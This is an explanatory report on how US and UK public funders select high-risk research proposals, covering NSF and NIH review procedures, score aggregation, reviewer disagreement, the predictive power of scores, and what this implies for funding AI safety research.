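# How public funding bodies choose early-stage, high-risk research, and what this means for AI safety

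## What are discretionary research grants, and who decides on them?

Governments fund research partly because companies underinvest in it, since much of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who did not pay for it. A good part of this public money reaches researchers as discretionary grants, which a funder may make or refuse on its own judgement of a proposal. Funders have no such choice over other public money. President Donald Trump's order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025) excludes from its definition of discretionary grants any money to which a law entitles the recipient, awards under a statutory formula, and disaster recovery grants. Britain has both kinds of funding. According to UK Research and Innovation's *How we make decisions* (last updated November 2024), experts assess individual research proposals, while Research England pays universities most of its money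 by a formula that counts research staff, the amount and quality of their research, and the income it brings in. Universities do not have to propose a project to receive this formula funding.

Discretionary research grants depend on someone's judgment of the proposals. Public funders either rank proposals by outside experts' scores or let a member of their own staff choose. The difference matters most for early-stage ideas, because there is little evidence for them and specialists may interpret it in opposite ways.

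### The route of a proposal

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university has an untried idea and wants money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering. The scientist is the first person who can stop the proposal, by deciding that applying is not worth the effort. NSF allows at least 90 days between announcing a funding opportunity and the deadline. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive, and in 2020 only 36% of new investigators won their first award on their first attempt. The university can also stop the proposal, since NSF does not accept proposals from organisations without a valid federal registration.

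The proposal then goes to a programme officer, the NSF staff member who organises its review and recommends whether to fund it. The officer can return it unreviewed if it breaks the formatting rules or does not answer the call. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a notice dated 8 December, also allows the officer to return a proposal that has too little content for reviewers to judge. According to a staff memo from the week before, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), this can happen even if the proposal contains every required part. The officer is then judging substance, so a researcher with a half-formed idea has more reason to worry about this rule than one with years of results.

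If the proposal survives, the programme officer picks the external reviewers, so staff influence the outcome before anyone gives a score. NSF used to require three reviews for most proposals. Since December 2025 it has required two, one of which may come from an NSF employee. The memo allows this only in rare cases where the officer has tried and failed to get two outside reviews, but the public notice doesn't include that condition. Reviewers judge the proposal's intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its possible benefit to society. No single reviewer has a veto. NSF tells applicants that a proposal can be funded without an "excellent" rating from every reviewer, and that unanimous "excellent" ratings don't guarantee funding.

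Reviewers may also meet as a panel to discuss the proposals, but the programme officer increasingly decides whether they do. Officers could already decline low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion, which NSF calls triage. In the memo, NSF strongly encouraged them to do this more and announced that they would also be able to recommend an award without discussion if the written reviews were good enough. Panellists lost the right to ask for a discussion of a proposal that the officer had set aside, which an enthusiast could have used to rescue an odd proposal with poor scores. NSF said it made the changes because a 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog and it had fewer staff to clear it.

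After the reviews, the programme officer considers them alongside the rest of the programme. The considerations NSF lists include whether the project takes a different approach from others, might transform a field even at high risk, or would build capacity in a new area. The officer recommends an award or a refusal to the division director, who generally gives the final scientific approval. (Some titles have changed; NSF has turned the five divisions of its mathematical and physical sciences directorate into sections.) A grants and agreements officer then checks the business, financial and policy side and signs last. Only this officer can commit NSF's money, so encouragement from a programme officer does not guarantee an award.

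Trump's August 2025 order required the head of every agency to designate a senior appointee, in most cases a political one, to set up a review of discretionary grants before the agency issues them. Appointees or their delegates must check that each award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. They must use their own judgement, and may not "routinely defer" to anyone's recommendation. Zhang (2025) reported in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* that, before the order, career civil servants generally made NSF's decisions on the advice of outside experts. NSF's December memo mentions a final sign-off by the foundation's chief science officer to keep awards in line with the order. The passage is about conference grants, but it describes the sign-off as "still" required, which suggests that it applies more widely.

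It is hard to tell how much these appointees will decide. Carrie Wolinetz, a former senior adviser at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told Zhang that no individual could be meaningfully involved in deciding on the institutes' 60,000 applications. She expected either a bottleneck or a box-ticking exercise. The rules may also change again. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a regulation for all federal grants that would give political appointees approval power and let agencies end active grants at any time if priorities changed, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026). Congress has barred OMB from taking the regulation further until 11 December 2026, and NSF has dropped its own matching changes until OMB issues a final version, according to *NSF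 Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). The delay does not apply to the 2025 order.

### Ranking by reviewers and choice by staff

Two simple models underlie this long route. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes the more common one. A group of experts evaluates a set of proposals, in a meeting or individually in writing. The agency then ranks the proposals by priority and funds as many as its budget allows. In a pure version, staff would follow the ranking strictly, but they would still have considerable power because they would choose the reviewers.

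In the other model, a staff member decides which research to fund. The standard example is DARPA, the US defence research agency, which hires scientists and engineers for short terms and lets them make these decisions. They may ask outside experts for an opinion but are free to ignore it.

Most agencies mix the two, and where an agency falls between them can be judged by what happens when staff and reviewers disagree. NIH is closer to pure ranking. Its applications go through two rounds of review, mostly by scientists from outside the government, before the director of an institute approves them. UKRI also relies on outsiders. Its applicants can usually reply to the reviewers' comments, and a panel of independent experts then compares the applications and recommends which to fund. NSF is nearer the middle, because its programme officers must obtain reviews but may make recommendations that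 go against them. ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA, collects outside scores for every full proposal, but a programme director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency almost always accepts. Trump's order rules out pure ranking for US federal grants, at least on paper, because appointees may no longer treat a panel's ranking as binding.

Supporters of ranking argue that it resists corruption and political influence. A researcher who loses can see that several independent people marked the proposal down. Critics call ranking slow, costly and biased towards safe work. Supporters of staff choice point to DARPA, where individuals backed ideas that a panel would have rejected. But agencies that pass over the highest-scoring proposals face complaints about fairness and transparency. For a long time, neither side had much evidence beyond experience. Goldstein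 and Kearney knew of no earlier empirical study of funding by individual discretion, and they note that agencies have tended to reform their procedures on intuition because few will experiment with them.

### How reviewers gained the upper hand

Having staff choose which proposals to fund is the older practice. Goldstein and Kearney trace modern review of US grant proposals to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s, drawing on a 1985 account by Rustum Roy. When a grants manager received a proposal at the edge of his expertise, he would mail a copy to a colleague and follow up with a phone call. The colleague gave a second opinion, and the manager made the decision.

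The historian Baldwin (2018), in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of “Peer Review”*, found that funders treated outside reports as optional through the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth. That changed in the United States in the 1970s, after a series of attacks on science funding. Scientists were under pressure to account for public money but wanted to keep their influence over how the government spent it. They argued that review by fellow experts made science credible, and that taking funding decisions out of expert hands would corrupt it. Political pressure on the agencies then moved power from programme staff to reviewers. On this account, external review became the norm because it settled a dispute about whom to trust with public money, before anyone had shown that it picked better projects.

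The settlement now looks less secure in the United States, where it began. Baldwin called its future there increasingly doubtful in a later conference talk, *Peer review*. NSF's memo shifts power from reviewers to programme officers, who usually know the field, while the 2025 order shifts it to appointees, who may not. An argument for trusting an expert's hunch therefore supports the memo but gives little support to the order.

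### Risk, uncertainty and novelty

Risk is the chance that a project will miss its aim, though people who complain that reviewers are too cautious often use "risky", "uncertain" and "novel" interchangeably. High-risk research will probably miss its aim, but would be very valuable if it succeeded. It can still be sound, and ARPA-E states in its calls for proposals that work "may be high risk, but must be feasible."

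Uncertainty means not knowing the odds. A drug company with long records may know that about one in twenty compounds of a certain type will work, so each new one is risky but its odds are fairly clear. Nobody has such records for a new kind of computer, and one expert may put the chance of success at 1% while another puts it at 30%. Goldstein and Kearney point out that commercial success is uncertain too, since a technology can work and still find no market.

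Novelty is how far a proposal departs from existing work. A biologist who applies a routine method to an unstudied species is doing something new at little risk. A tenth attempt at a famous problem by a familiar route is hardly novel but will probably fail.

The remedy depends on what puts reviewers off. If they dislike likely failure, the funder can ask them to judge a group of projects together. If they distrust the unfamiliar, the funder may need different reviewers. If they cannot estimate the odds, a small exploratory grant could provide some evidence before the funder commits to a large one.

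### Why fund projects that will probably fail?

If a funder backs 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, each will probably fail. But the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If each project costs $1 million and a success is worth $100 million to the public, the funder spends $20 million for an average return of $100 million. Twenty safe projects at the same price, each with a 90% chance of producing something worth $2 million, would return $36 million on average.

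A reviewer who reads one proposal at a time cannot see this. Each of the 20 will most likely fail, so a panel that rejected every proposal likely to fail would fund none of them. Someone has to consider the proposals together, which is part of a programme officer's job at NSF. The National Science Board (2026), which sets policy for the foundation, concluded in February that staff who run programmes should have the power to build portfolios. In September, Stone (2026) announced a portfolio approach for the whole foundation in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*.

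The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each project's true chance of success is 1% and not 5%, the chance of at least one success among the 20 falls to 18%, and a funder can rarely tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance when an idea is untried. The chance of at least one success also falls if the projects tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that all 20 rest on one theory, which has a 50% chance of being right, and that each has a 10% chance of success if the theory is right and none if it is wrong. Each project still has a 5% chance, but the chance of at least one success drops from 64% to 44%. If the projects always succeed or fail together, it is 5%, the same as for a single project. A funder that wants the benefit of many attempts therefore has to spread them over different ideas.

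### AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment research, one part of it, tries to make systems act as intended. Much of the field is early-stage because its methods are unsettled. Some researchers study what happens inside trained models, some test finished systems for dangerous abilities, some design ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them, and others develop mathematical theory that may not apply to the systems companies build. No accepted measurement shows that a system is safe, so reviewers have no standard way to judge a proposal's promise. Researchers also disagree about which problems matter most. Some prioritize the failures of systems already in use, such as errors and unfair treatment, while others prioritize the possibility that a more capable system will escape human control. Two qualified reviewers can therefore agree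 that a proposed experiment would work and still give it opposite scores, because only one of them thinks the problem is worth solving.

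## How do numerical scores decide which proposals are funded, and how well do they predict results?

NIH, the US medical research funder, combines a panel's opinions of a proposal into a single score. Until the end of 2025, about half of its institutes made most of their funding decisions by that score. NIH no longer allows this, and in August 2026 it proposed hiding the score from applicants and even from its own staff. Whether hiding it would do harm depends partly on how well the score predicts a project's results.

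### From a reviewer's score to a percentile

NIH sends each application to a review panel, known as a study section, and assigns at least three of the panel's members to write critiques. Since January 2025, these reviewers have assessed most research project grants under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which groups the criteria into three factors. They give one score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best, for the importance of the research, including its innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. They don't score expertise and resources, and only judge whether the team and its institution have what the project needs. NIH made this change so that reputation would have less influence on the result.

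Each assigned reviewer also gives a preliminary score from 1 to 9 for overall impact, meaning the likelihood that the project will have a strong and lasting influence on its field. Reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, with no formula linking this score to the others, according to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases. They may give an exceptional score to important work that is not innovative, for example. Two reviewers can therefore agree on a proposal's strengths and weaknesses and still score it differently.

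The preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses. Panels normally discuss about half of the applications, those with the better scores. In September 2026, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* kept the share at 30–35% for most meetings because NIH had a record number of applications, more than 35,000, under review for its next funding round. Applications the panel does not discuss receive no final score.

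After the discussion, the assigned reviewers enter their scores where the other members can see them. Every member without a conflict of interest then votes privately, using a whole number from 1 to 9. NIH averages the votes, rounds the result to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. If 19 members of a 20-member panel vote 2 and one votes 8, the average is 2.3 and the score is 23, whereas a unanimous vote of 2 would have given 20. Most of these voters did not write a critique and have just seen the scores of the colleagues who did, so the 20 votes are not independent.

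Some panels score more generously than others, so NIH also gives many applications a percentile. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's neurological institute (NINDS), the percentile ranks an application against others the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. If the panel reviewed 300 applications and 30 of them scored better, the percentile is about 10. A score of 25 may therefore earn a good percentile from a harsh panel and a mediocre one from a generous panel. Percentiles don't correct for the quality of the competition, so a panel that happens to receive many excellent applications still has to rank most of them far down its list.

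### The end of the payline

Institutes with a payline normally funded every application up to that cutoff, so they had little left to decide once applications were scored. NIAID explained in 2009 that with a payline at the 12th percentile, for example, it would automatically fund every application for an R01, NIH's standard research project grant, that ranked 12 or lower and had no administrative problems. Staff also funded some applications that scored worse than the payline, known as promoted projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that these made up 13% of the R01 applications funded in fiscal years 2003–2007, as Fang, Bowen and Casadevall note in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016).

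In November 2025, NIH ruled in *Leveraging Funding Policies* (NIH, 2025) that institutes "must not rely on" paylines when planning awards, starting with the January 2026 funding round. Institutes must now consider everything the reviewers wrote, their own priorities and budgets, the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding, and the spread of money across the country. NIH argued in *Implementing a Unified NIH Funding Strategy* (NIH, 2025), which announced the change, that applicants had found paylines confusing and that decisions based on the score alone wasted the rest of the review.

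The sentence that bans paylines has a footnote citing President Trump's August 2025 order, which bars appointees from routinely deferring to reviewers' recommendations. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, nevertheless called the strategy "very much a homegrown" one in a webinar that NIH (2026) published as *Understanding NIH's Unified Funding Strategy*. About half of the institutes already worked without paylines, but the footnote suggests that the order helped extend the practice to the rest.

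Without a payline, programme officers have more work. At the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which had departed from the ranking for years, they read the full reviews and decide how serious the objections are. They may ask an applicant to answer a concern about methods, and they have to justify any award to an application that scored poorly. The institute's director, Nora Volkow, said in the webinar that this makes much more work for her staff. Programme officers may also argue against an application in the first percentile. Volkow said many high-scoring applications had proposed essentially the same work that her institute had funded for many years. The institute for biomedical imaging used to combine a payline with an "Expanded Opportunity Zone" for promising applications that fell just outside it, and now treats every application as it once treated those in the zone.

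An application can even win funding without a final score. According to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026), panels now label some of the applications they do not discuss "competitive but not discussed", and programme staff may recommend these to the institute's director. DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous biomedical scientist who reviews for NIH, estimates in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that this group makes up about the middle third of applications. If that is right, roughly two-thirds of all applications are now open to consideration.

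The same blogger, DrugMonkey, writes that the share of applications NIH funds fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal year 2025, largely because NIH began to pay for several years of a grant at once. The percentile up to which NIH funded virtually every application fell from about 9 to 4. DrugMonkey then checked one panel's applications and found that few had won money in 2026, and that some of the winners could not have had outstanding scores. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one panel and the blogger never saw the final scores. Still, when an institute cannot afford all the applications that reviewers rated highly, its staff have to choose among them.

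### Means, medians and the lone dissenter

A funder that wants to follow its reviewers still has to decide how to combine their scores, and that decision can change which proposal is funded. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a five-point scale, where 5 is best, and the funder can afford one grant. All three give proposal A a 4. Two give proposal B a 5, and the third gives it a 1.

| Rule | A: 4, 4, 4 | B: 5, 5, 1 | Winner |
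|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.7 | A |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 | A |
| Median (middle score) | 4 | 5 | B |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 | B |

The reviewers' scores are the same in every row. Under the mean, the result depends on how strongly the third reviewer dislikes B. If that reviewer had given it a 2, the proposals would have tied, and with a 3, B would have won. A reviewer who wants a proposal rejected therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Under the median, exaggerating makes no difference, because B's middle score stays at 5 whether the lowest score is 1 or 4. A single reviewer can block a proposal under the minimum or get it funded under the maximum.

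However, the median doesn't always favour unusual ideas. If a proposal scores 5, 1 and 1, its median is 1, so the enthusiastic reviewer's 5 has no effect. The 5 does raise the mean, to 2.3. A median limits the effect of one critic on a proposal that most reviewers love, but an idea that only one reviewer in three understands does better under a mean.

NIH uses the mean, and its own leaders have criticised it for hiding disagreement among reviewers. In the webinar, Jon Lorsch, who oversees NIH's outside grants, compared an application that three reviewers score 3, 3 and 3 with one they score 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, the whole panel could still give both a final score of 30. Staff who saw only that score would not know that the reviewers initially agreed about the first application and disagreed widely about the second.

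Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), part of UKRI, ranks applications by their median score, according to guidance last updated in February 2025. Two or three panel members introduce each application and suggest scores. After the panel discusses the application, every member scores it anonymously from 1 to 10. MRC rounds the median to a whole number and works out how far down the ranking it can afford to fund.

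MRC scores applications in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so many tie, and the money often runs out in the middle of a tied group. MRC then considers that group again and chooses by quality, likely impact and fit with its priorities. Its four research boards also give special consideration to new investigators and to areas where they have identified an opportunity. MRC uses this judgement only among applications with the same score, whereas NIH staff may now use judgement across the whole list.

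### How far do reviewers agree?

Whichever rule a funder adopts, the score depends on who reviews the proposal. Pier and colleagues (2018) staged mock NIH panels and found that reviewers of the same applications did not agree on their quality.

Even moderate disagreement makes a score imprecise when few people vote. Suppose that votes on one application have a standard deviation of 1 point on NIH's nine-point scale, which means that a typical vote lies about a point from the average. The standard error of the average, which measures how far chance would typically shift it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of votes. With three votes, it is 0.58, or nearly 6 points on the final scale of 10 to 90. With 20 independent votes, it is 0.22, or about 2 points, so a funder could not confidently distinguish a score of 20 from one of 22. Reducing the error to one point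 would take 100 reviewers. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly concluded that NIH usually has too few reviewers for statistical precision.

Disagreement between reviewers matters most near the top, where funders make their hardest choices. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) examined pairs of reviewers who scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. It measured how often both reviewers' scores fell on the same side of a hypothetical cutoff of 2.0, which the reviewers did not know about. This happened for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise in the subject agreed no more often.

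Part of that gap is due to the position of the cutoff. Two reviewers who give a weak application 3.0 and 4.0 agree that it falls short, even though their scores differ by a whole point. If the cutoff lies between 1.8 and 2.1, two reviewers who give a strong application those scores disagree about whether to fund it, despite being only 0.3 apart. The pairs' scores were further apart for the weaker applications. Reviewers may therefore be quite good at recognising poor work but of little help in deciding which applications get the last few grants.

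*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) looks more reassuring. It analysed 24,897 proposals to an EU programme between 2007 and 2013. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a joint score. On a scale of 0 to 100, their separate scores typically lay about 5 points from their average. All three disagreed in 8.3% of cases, and one disagreed with the other two in another 5.7%. The average of the separate scores closely matched the joint score, which suggests that the meetings seldom changed the result much. But these figures cover strong and weak proposals alike, and where many good proposals score within a few points of a cutoff, a 5-point difference can still decide which are funded.

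Funders probably can't remove much of the disagreement between reviewers by choosing them differently. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, following a plan published in advance to guard against picking out convenient results afterwards. It tested whether disagreement was related to the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, and features of the application. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, and several other factors had a detectable effect, but most of the effects were small.

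It is unclear whether a funder should want to remove all disagreement among reviewers. Adding reviewers will average out disagreement that comes from haste or misreading. But when reviewers disagree about which problems matter, as in AI safety, adding more would give a more precise average opinion without showing whose opinion was right.

### Do better scores predict better results?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested how well NIH's percentiles predicted the results of 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations of those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others.

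A grant with a percentile about 10 points worse went on to have 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer related patents. Li and Agha adjusted these figures for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution, to rule out the possibility that reviewers had simply recognised successful scientists who would have produced well-cited work anyway. Before they controlled for the applicant's publication record, the drop in citations was about 20%, so information on the applicant's CV explained some of the scores' apparent predictive power, but not most of it.

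Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data a year later and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because paylines seldom exceeded 20 and had been near 10 at some institutes. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants in the top two percentiles received significantly more citations than the rest, but between the 3rd and the 20th percentile, reviewers could hardly tell more productive grants from less productive ones. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

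They also divided the grants into a more cited half and a less cited half, and measured how well the percentile separated them. The percentile scored 0.54 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If someone picked one grant at random from each half and guessed that the one with the better percentile was the more cited, they would be right about 54% of the time.

These findings can both be true, because the results of individual grants vary enormously. The average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from that average is about 44 citations, which is small compared with the usual difference between two grants. A funder with tens of thousands of grants would still notice a 15% difference between two large groups. Li and Agha's estimate implies that proposals that miss a payline by 3 percentile points would get about 5%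 fewer citations on average, which is almost no help in predicting how one project will do. The scores are of some use for sorting a large pool of applications, but they cannot justify funding a proposal at the 10th percentile and rejecting one at the 13th.

### What funded grants cannot reveal

Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, which makes scores look less informative than they are. Most weak applications never enter the data, so nobody can see how well reviewers did at rejecting them. Similarly, entrance exam results may barely predict later grades among students who passed, even if those who failed would have struggled badly.

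To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that scores and results both follow a bell curve, and that scores account for 4% of the variation in results among all applicants. If the funder supports only the best-scoring fifth, scores will account for about 0.9% of the variation among the funded projects, close to the 1% that Fang and colleagues found. This figure is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve. But it suggests that NIH's scores might explain about four times as much of the variation among all applications as among funded ones, which would still leave about 96% due to other things.

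Staff presumably promoted the poorly scored applications in which they saw something the score had missed. If they chose well, the promoted projects were better than most applications with similar scores, which makes the scores look less predictive than they were. However, Fang and colleagues point out that NIH tended to fund these exceptions late in the year and often cut their budgets, which could have made them less productive for reasons that reviewers had not foreseen. That would make the scores look more predictive than they were.

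Researchers also cannot solve the problem by following up the rejected applicants. Many of those projects never happen, and the ones that do may have less money. A grant itself helps a scientist publish, so a gap in results between funded and rejected applicants would partly reflect the money. To test its reviewers properly, a funder would have to support some proposals regardless of their scores, including low-scoring ones.

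Volkow described a similar case, in which her institute used extra money from a government stimulus package to fund applications that had narrowly missed the cutoff. It later compared them with those that had made it and found no differences. She concluded that the score does not predict success, but the comparison cannot show this, because the applications had almost the same scores and nobody would expect them to differ much. It does show that the institute lost nothing noticeable by moving its cutoff a little.

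The results of all these studies also depend on what they count as success. A project that proves a popular theory wrong may save others years of work yet attract few citations. Memoli himself said that NIH's success means better health, not just papers. By that standard, studies of papers and citations are an uncertain guide to whether NIH should trust its reviewers, especially for high-risk research, where most of the value may come from a few projects.

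Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the best 20% of applications, and that NIH then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. The evidence supports both options equally. It shows that reviewers' scores barely separate one good application from another, but it includes no test of whether programme officers would do better.

### The proposal to hide the scores

NIH cited the weakness of scores when it proposed, on 14 August 2026, to stop releasing them. Under NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), panels would vote as they do now, and NIH would still calculate the average but use it only to put each application into one of three categories. The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% "competitive" and the rest "not discussed". Applicants, universities, programme staff, institute leaders and the advisory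 councils that carry out the second stage of review would see the category but not the final score or percentile.

Staff would still receive the written critiques, a summary of the discussion and the assigned reviewers' scores for each factor. NIH expects staff to read these more closely without an overall score. It made the categories large to keep them from becoming new paylines and to encourage staff to consider more applications, according to its *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026). NIH also wants its practice to be closer to that of NSF and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

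The top category would hold far more applications than NIH can fund. If 25% of applications are "most competitive" and NIH funds 13%, about half of the top category will receive nothing, even if staff never choose from a lower one. Reviewers would have no collective say in which half is funded. This is the main objection of the Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026), which argues that peer review would become an eligibility screen and give administrative priorities more influence. The shared label would also hide the difference between a 3rd-percentile application and a 24th-percentile one, although Fang and colleagues found that reviewers could identify the very best grants to some extent.

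Lorsch's comparison of two applications with a final score of 30 shows that an average loses information about disagreement. That is a good reason to give staff the individual votes or their spread as well, but it does not support NIH's case, because a category loses more information than an average does. SfN makes the related point that NIH's own policy directs institutes to consider peer review "in its entirety" but would now deny them part of it. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) adds that the final score is the only result of the process that includes every panel member's vote. The critiques and factor scores come from the few members assigned to the application.

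Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, also warns that programme officers without scores may piece together unofficial rankings from the critiques and keep no record of them. The blogger DrugMonkey expects reviewers to adapt too. Reviewers have long used the score to tell staff "fund this!", and without it they may put that message in their critiques, in whatever words they think will please the agency's leaders. DrugMonkey's mocking examples include praising a university's location and calling a scientist in their fifties "young".

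Applicants would have less information when deciding whether to resubmit. Marcum notes that "competitive" would cover everything from the 26th to the 50th percentile, so applicants could not tell a near miss from a proposal that needs a complete redesign. The studies of reviewer disagreement weaken this objection a little, since a score that might have been several points different with other reviewers is a poor guide to resubmission. But the difference between the 26th and 50th percentiles is large enough to be useful to applicants.

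The strongest argument for keeping the scores is that they provide a record of when staff depart from the ranking, which is useful even if the scores are inaccurate. If staff pass over an application in the 2nd percentile to fund one in the 20th, an advisory council or Congress can see that and ask why. If both applications are labeled "most competitive", the record doesn't show that staff chose the lower-ranked one. This record matters more when a funder gives its staff more discretion, especially if political appointees also have to approve the awards.

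Several critics proposed compromises. AIBS asked NIH to test any change in a pilot and to keep sharing scores with staff and councils. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, suggested publishing the categories alongside the scores once NIH had released an analysis of the likely effects. Marcum, by contrast, would publish the scores of all applications, funded or not, so that outsiders could check whether an agency supports a wide range of ideas or favours a few theories.

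NIH stopped taking comments on 13 October 2026. It has promised to publish an analysis of them and to use them in a final recommendation. DrugMonkey still described the change as a proposal on 2 November, and NIH appears not to have announced a decision since.

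## Does peer review turn down risky and novel research?

Critics of peer review argue that reviewers' mistakes fall mainly on risky and unfamiliar ideas. This is a stronger complaint than saying that scores predict poorly, since those mistakes could be spread evenly across all kinds of research. For decades critics relied on anecdotes from eminent scientists. Newer studies mostly support the complaint about risk, at least at NIH, but conflict on novelty. None can fully separate a bias against bold proposals from a fair judgement that many bold proposals are weak.

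### Which grants NIH renews

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied the renewal of NIH's R01 grants. When an R01 is expiring, its holder can apply for another round of funding, and a panel scores the application. They tracked 103,164 rounds of funding awarded to 37,222 scientists between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45% of those rounds.

They measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers that acknowledged the grant. The first, "extreme tail outcomes", is the gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers, since a risky project should produce both hits and failures. The second is disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it but not the work it built on, which suggests it replaced that work. The other two measures use the subject terms that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers.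 A scientist who is "pivoting" combines terms that did not appear together in their own papers of the previous five years. One who is "standing out" combines terms that do not appear together in any other grant the same institute funded through the same panel that year.

Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants from the same panel and institute. They adjusted for the year, the length of the grant, the scientist's gender, degree, career stage, earlier citations and earlier NIH funding, and the amount of NIH money the institution received. On every measure, NIH renewed the riskiest grants less often than the safest. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the top and bottom tenths of each measure.

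| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate | Gap after also adjusting for the grant's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The first gap means that the riskiest grants won about a fifth fewer renewals than the safest. The last column also adjusts for how many papers the scientist published during the grant and how prestigious the journals were. Panels ought to reward productive scientists, and without this adjustment some of that reward could look like a penalty for risk. But a risky project that fails produces fewer and less prominent papers, so the adjustment also removes part of the penalty that the researchers wanted to measure.

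Two of the measures are less convincing than the third. The first counts a grant as safe if the gap between its most and least cited papers is small, even if all of them were highly cited. Panels may have renewed such grants because the work was good, which could partly explain why the difference in renewal rates halves after the adjustment for papers. On disruption, most of the difference comes from the least disruptive grants, which NIH renewed 8.9 points more often than those in the middle. It renewed the most disruptive grants only 2.2 points less often than the middle, and slightly more often after the adjustment. NIH therefore seems to have favoured work that consolidates a field more than it penalised work that disrupts one. The evidence on pivoting is stronger, because renewal rates for the most and least adventurous grants both differ clearly from the middle with or without the adjustment.

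The penalty was larger for new investigators, meaning scientists in the first round of their first R01, than for other scientists. It was about 80% larger for standing out, a third larger for extreme tail outcomes and a quarter larger for pivoting, though the extra penalty for pivoting was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for papers. The difference for disruption was small and uncertain. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences seem to have gained from standing out, but the data included few of them.

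Azoulay and Greenblatt see this pattern as a sign that the penalty is too large. They argue that a funder should be most tolerant of risk where it knows least about a project's potential value, and it knows little about newcomers. A more charitable reading is that a panel with little other information about a newcomer will reasonably give more weight to odd or uneven results, whereas it can trust that an academy member had a good reason for trying something strange. Each panel could then be judging its applications sensibly, while NIH as a whole lost the benefit of betting on many newcomers.

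Among papers from renewed grants, patents cited those from the most disruptive group about twice as often as those from the middle group. We would expect this if panels held risky work to a higher standard, because only the best of it would get through. But a few very large successes could also raise the average, even if the weakest risky grant that NIH renewed was no better than the weakest safe one. The advantage disappeared on extreme tail outcomes after the adjustment for papers.

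### What renewals say about first applications

Like the earlier studies of NIH's percentiles, this study covers only funded grants, so Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that their estimates are a lower bound. If panels also reject risky proposals when scientists first apply, the riskiest ones never enter the data. Some scientists may not even submit their boldest ideas.

This is plausible, but the conclusion could reverse for first applications, because only at renewal does the panel know how the project turned out. A panel that cared only about results would mark down a renewal application from a scientist who took a risk and failed, but it might not object to a risky first proposal, which has no results yet. In the abstract of a later version, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice made in advance, but they still infer that choice from what the scientist later published. They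 also assume that a project that was risky in one round stays risky in the next.

The study has other, less important weaknesses. Some grants may have ended because their holders never applied for renewal, but this was probably uncommon. NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and renewed 35.9% of the grants in the study. If many holders had not applied, the second figure would be well below the first. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which are the most complete failures. Unmeasured differences between scientists could explain some of the penalty, but a standard test suggests that they would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain all of it. The study's strengths are that it covers important decisions by real panels over 35 years and that the penalty stayed fairly stable over that time.

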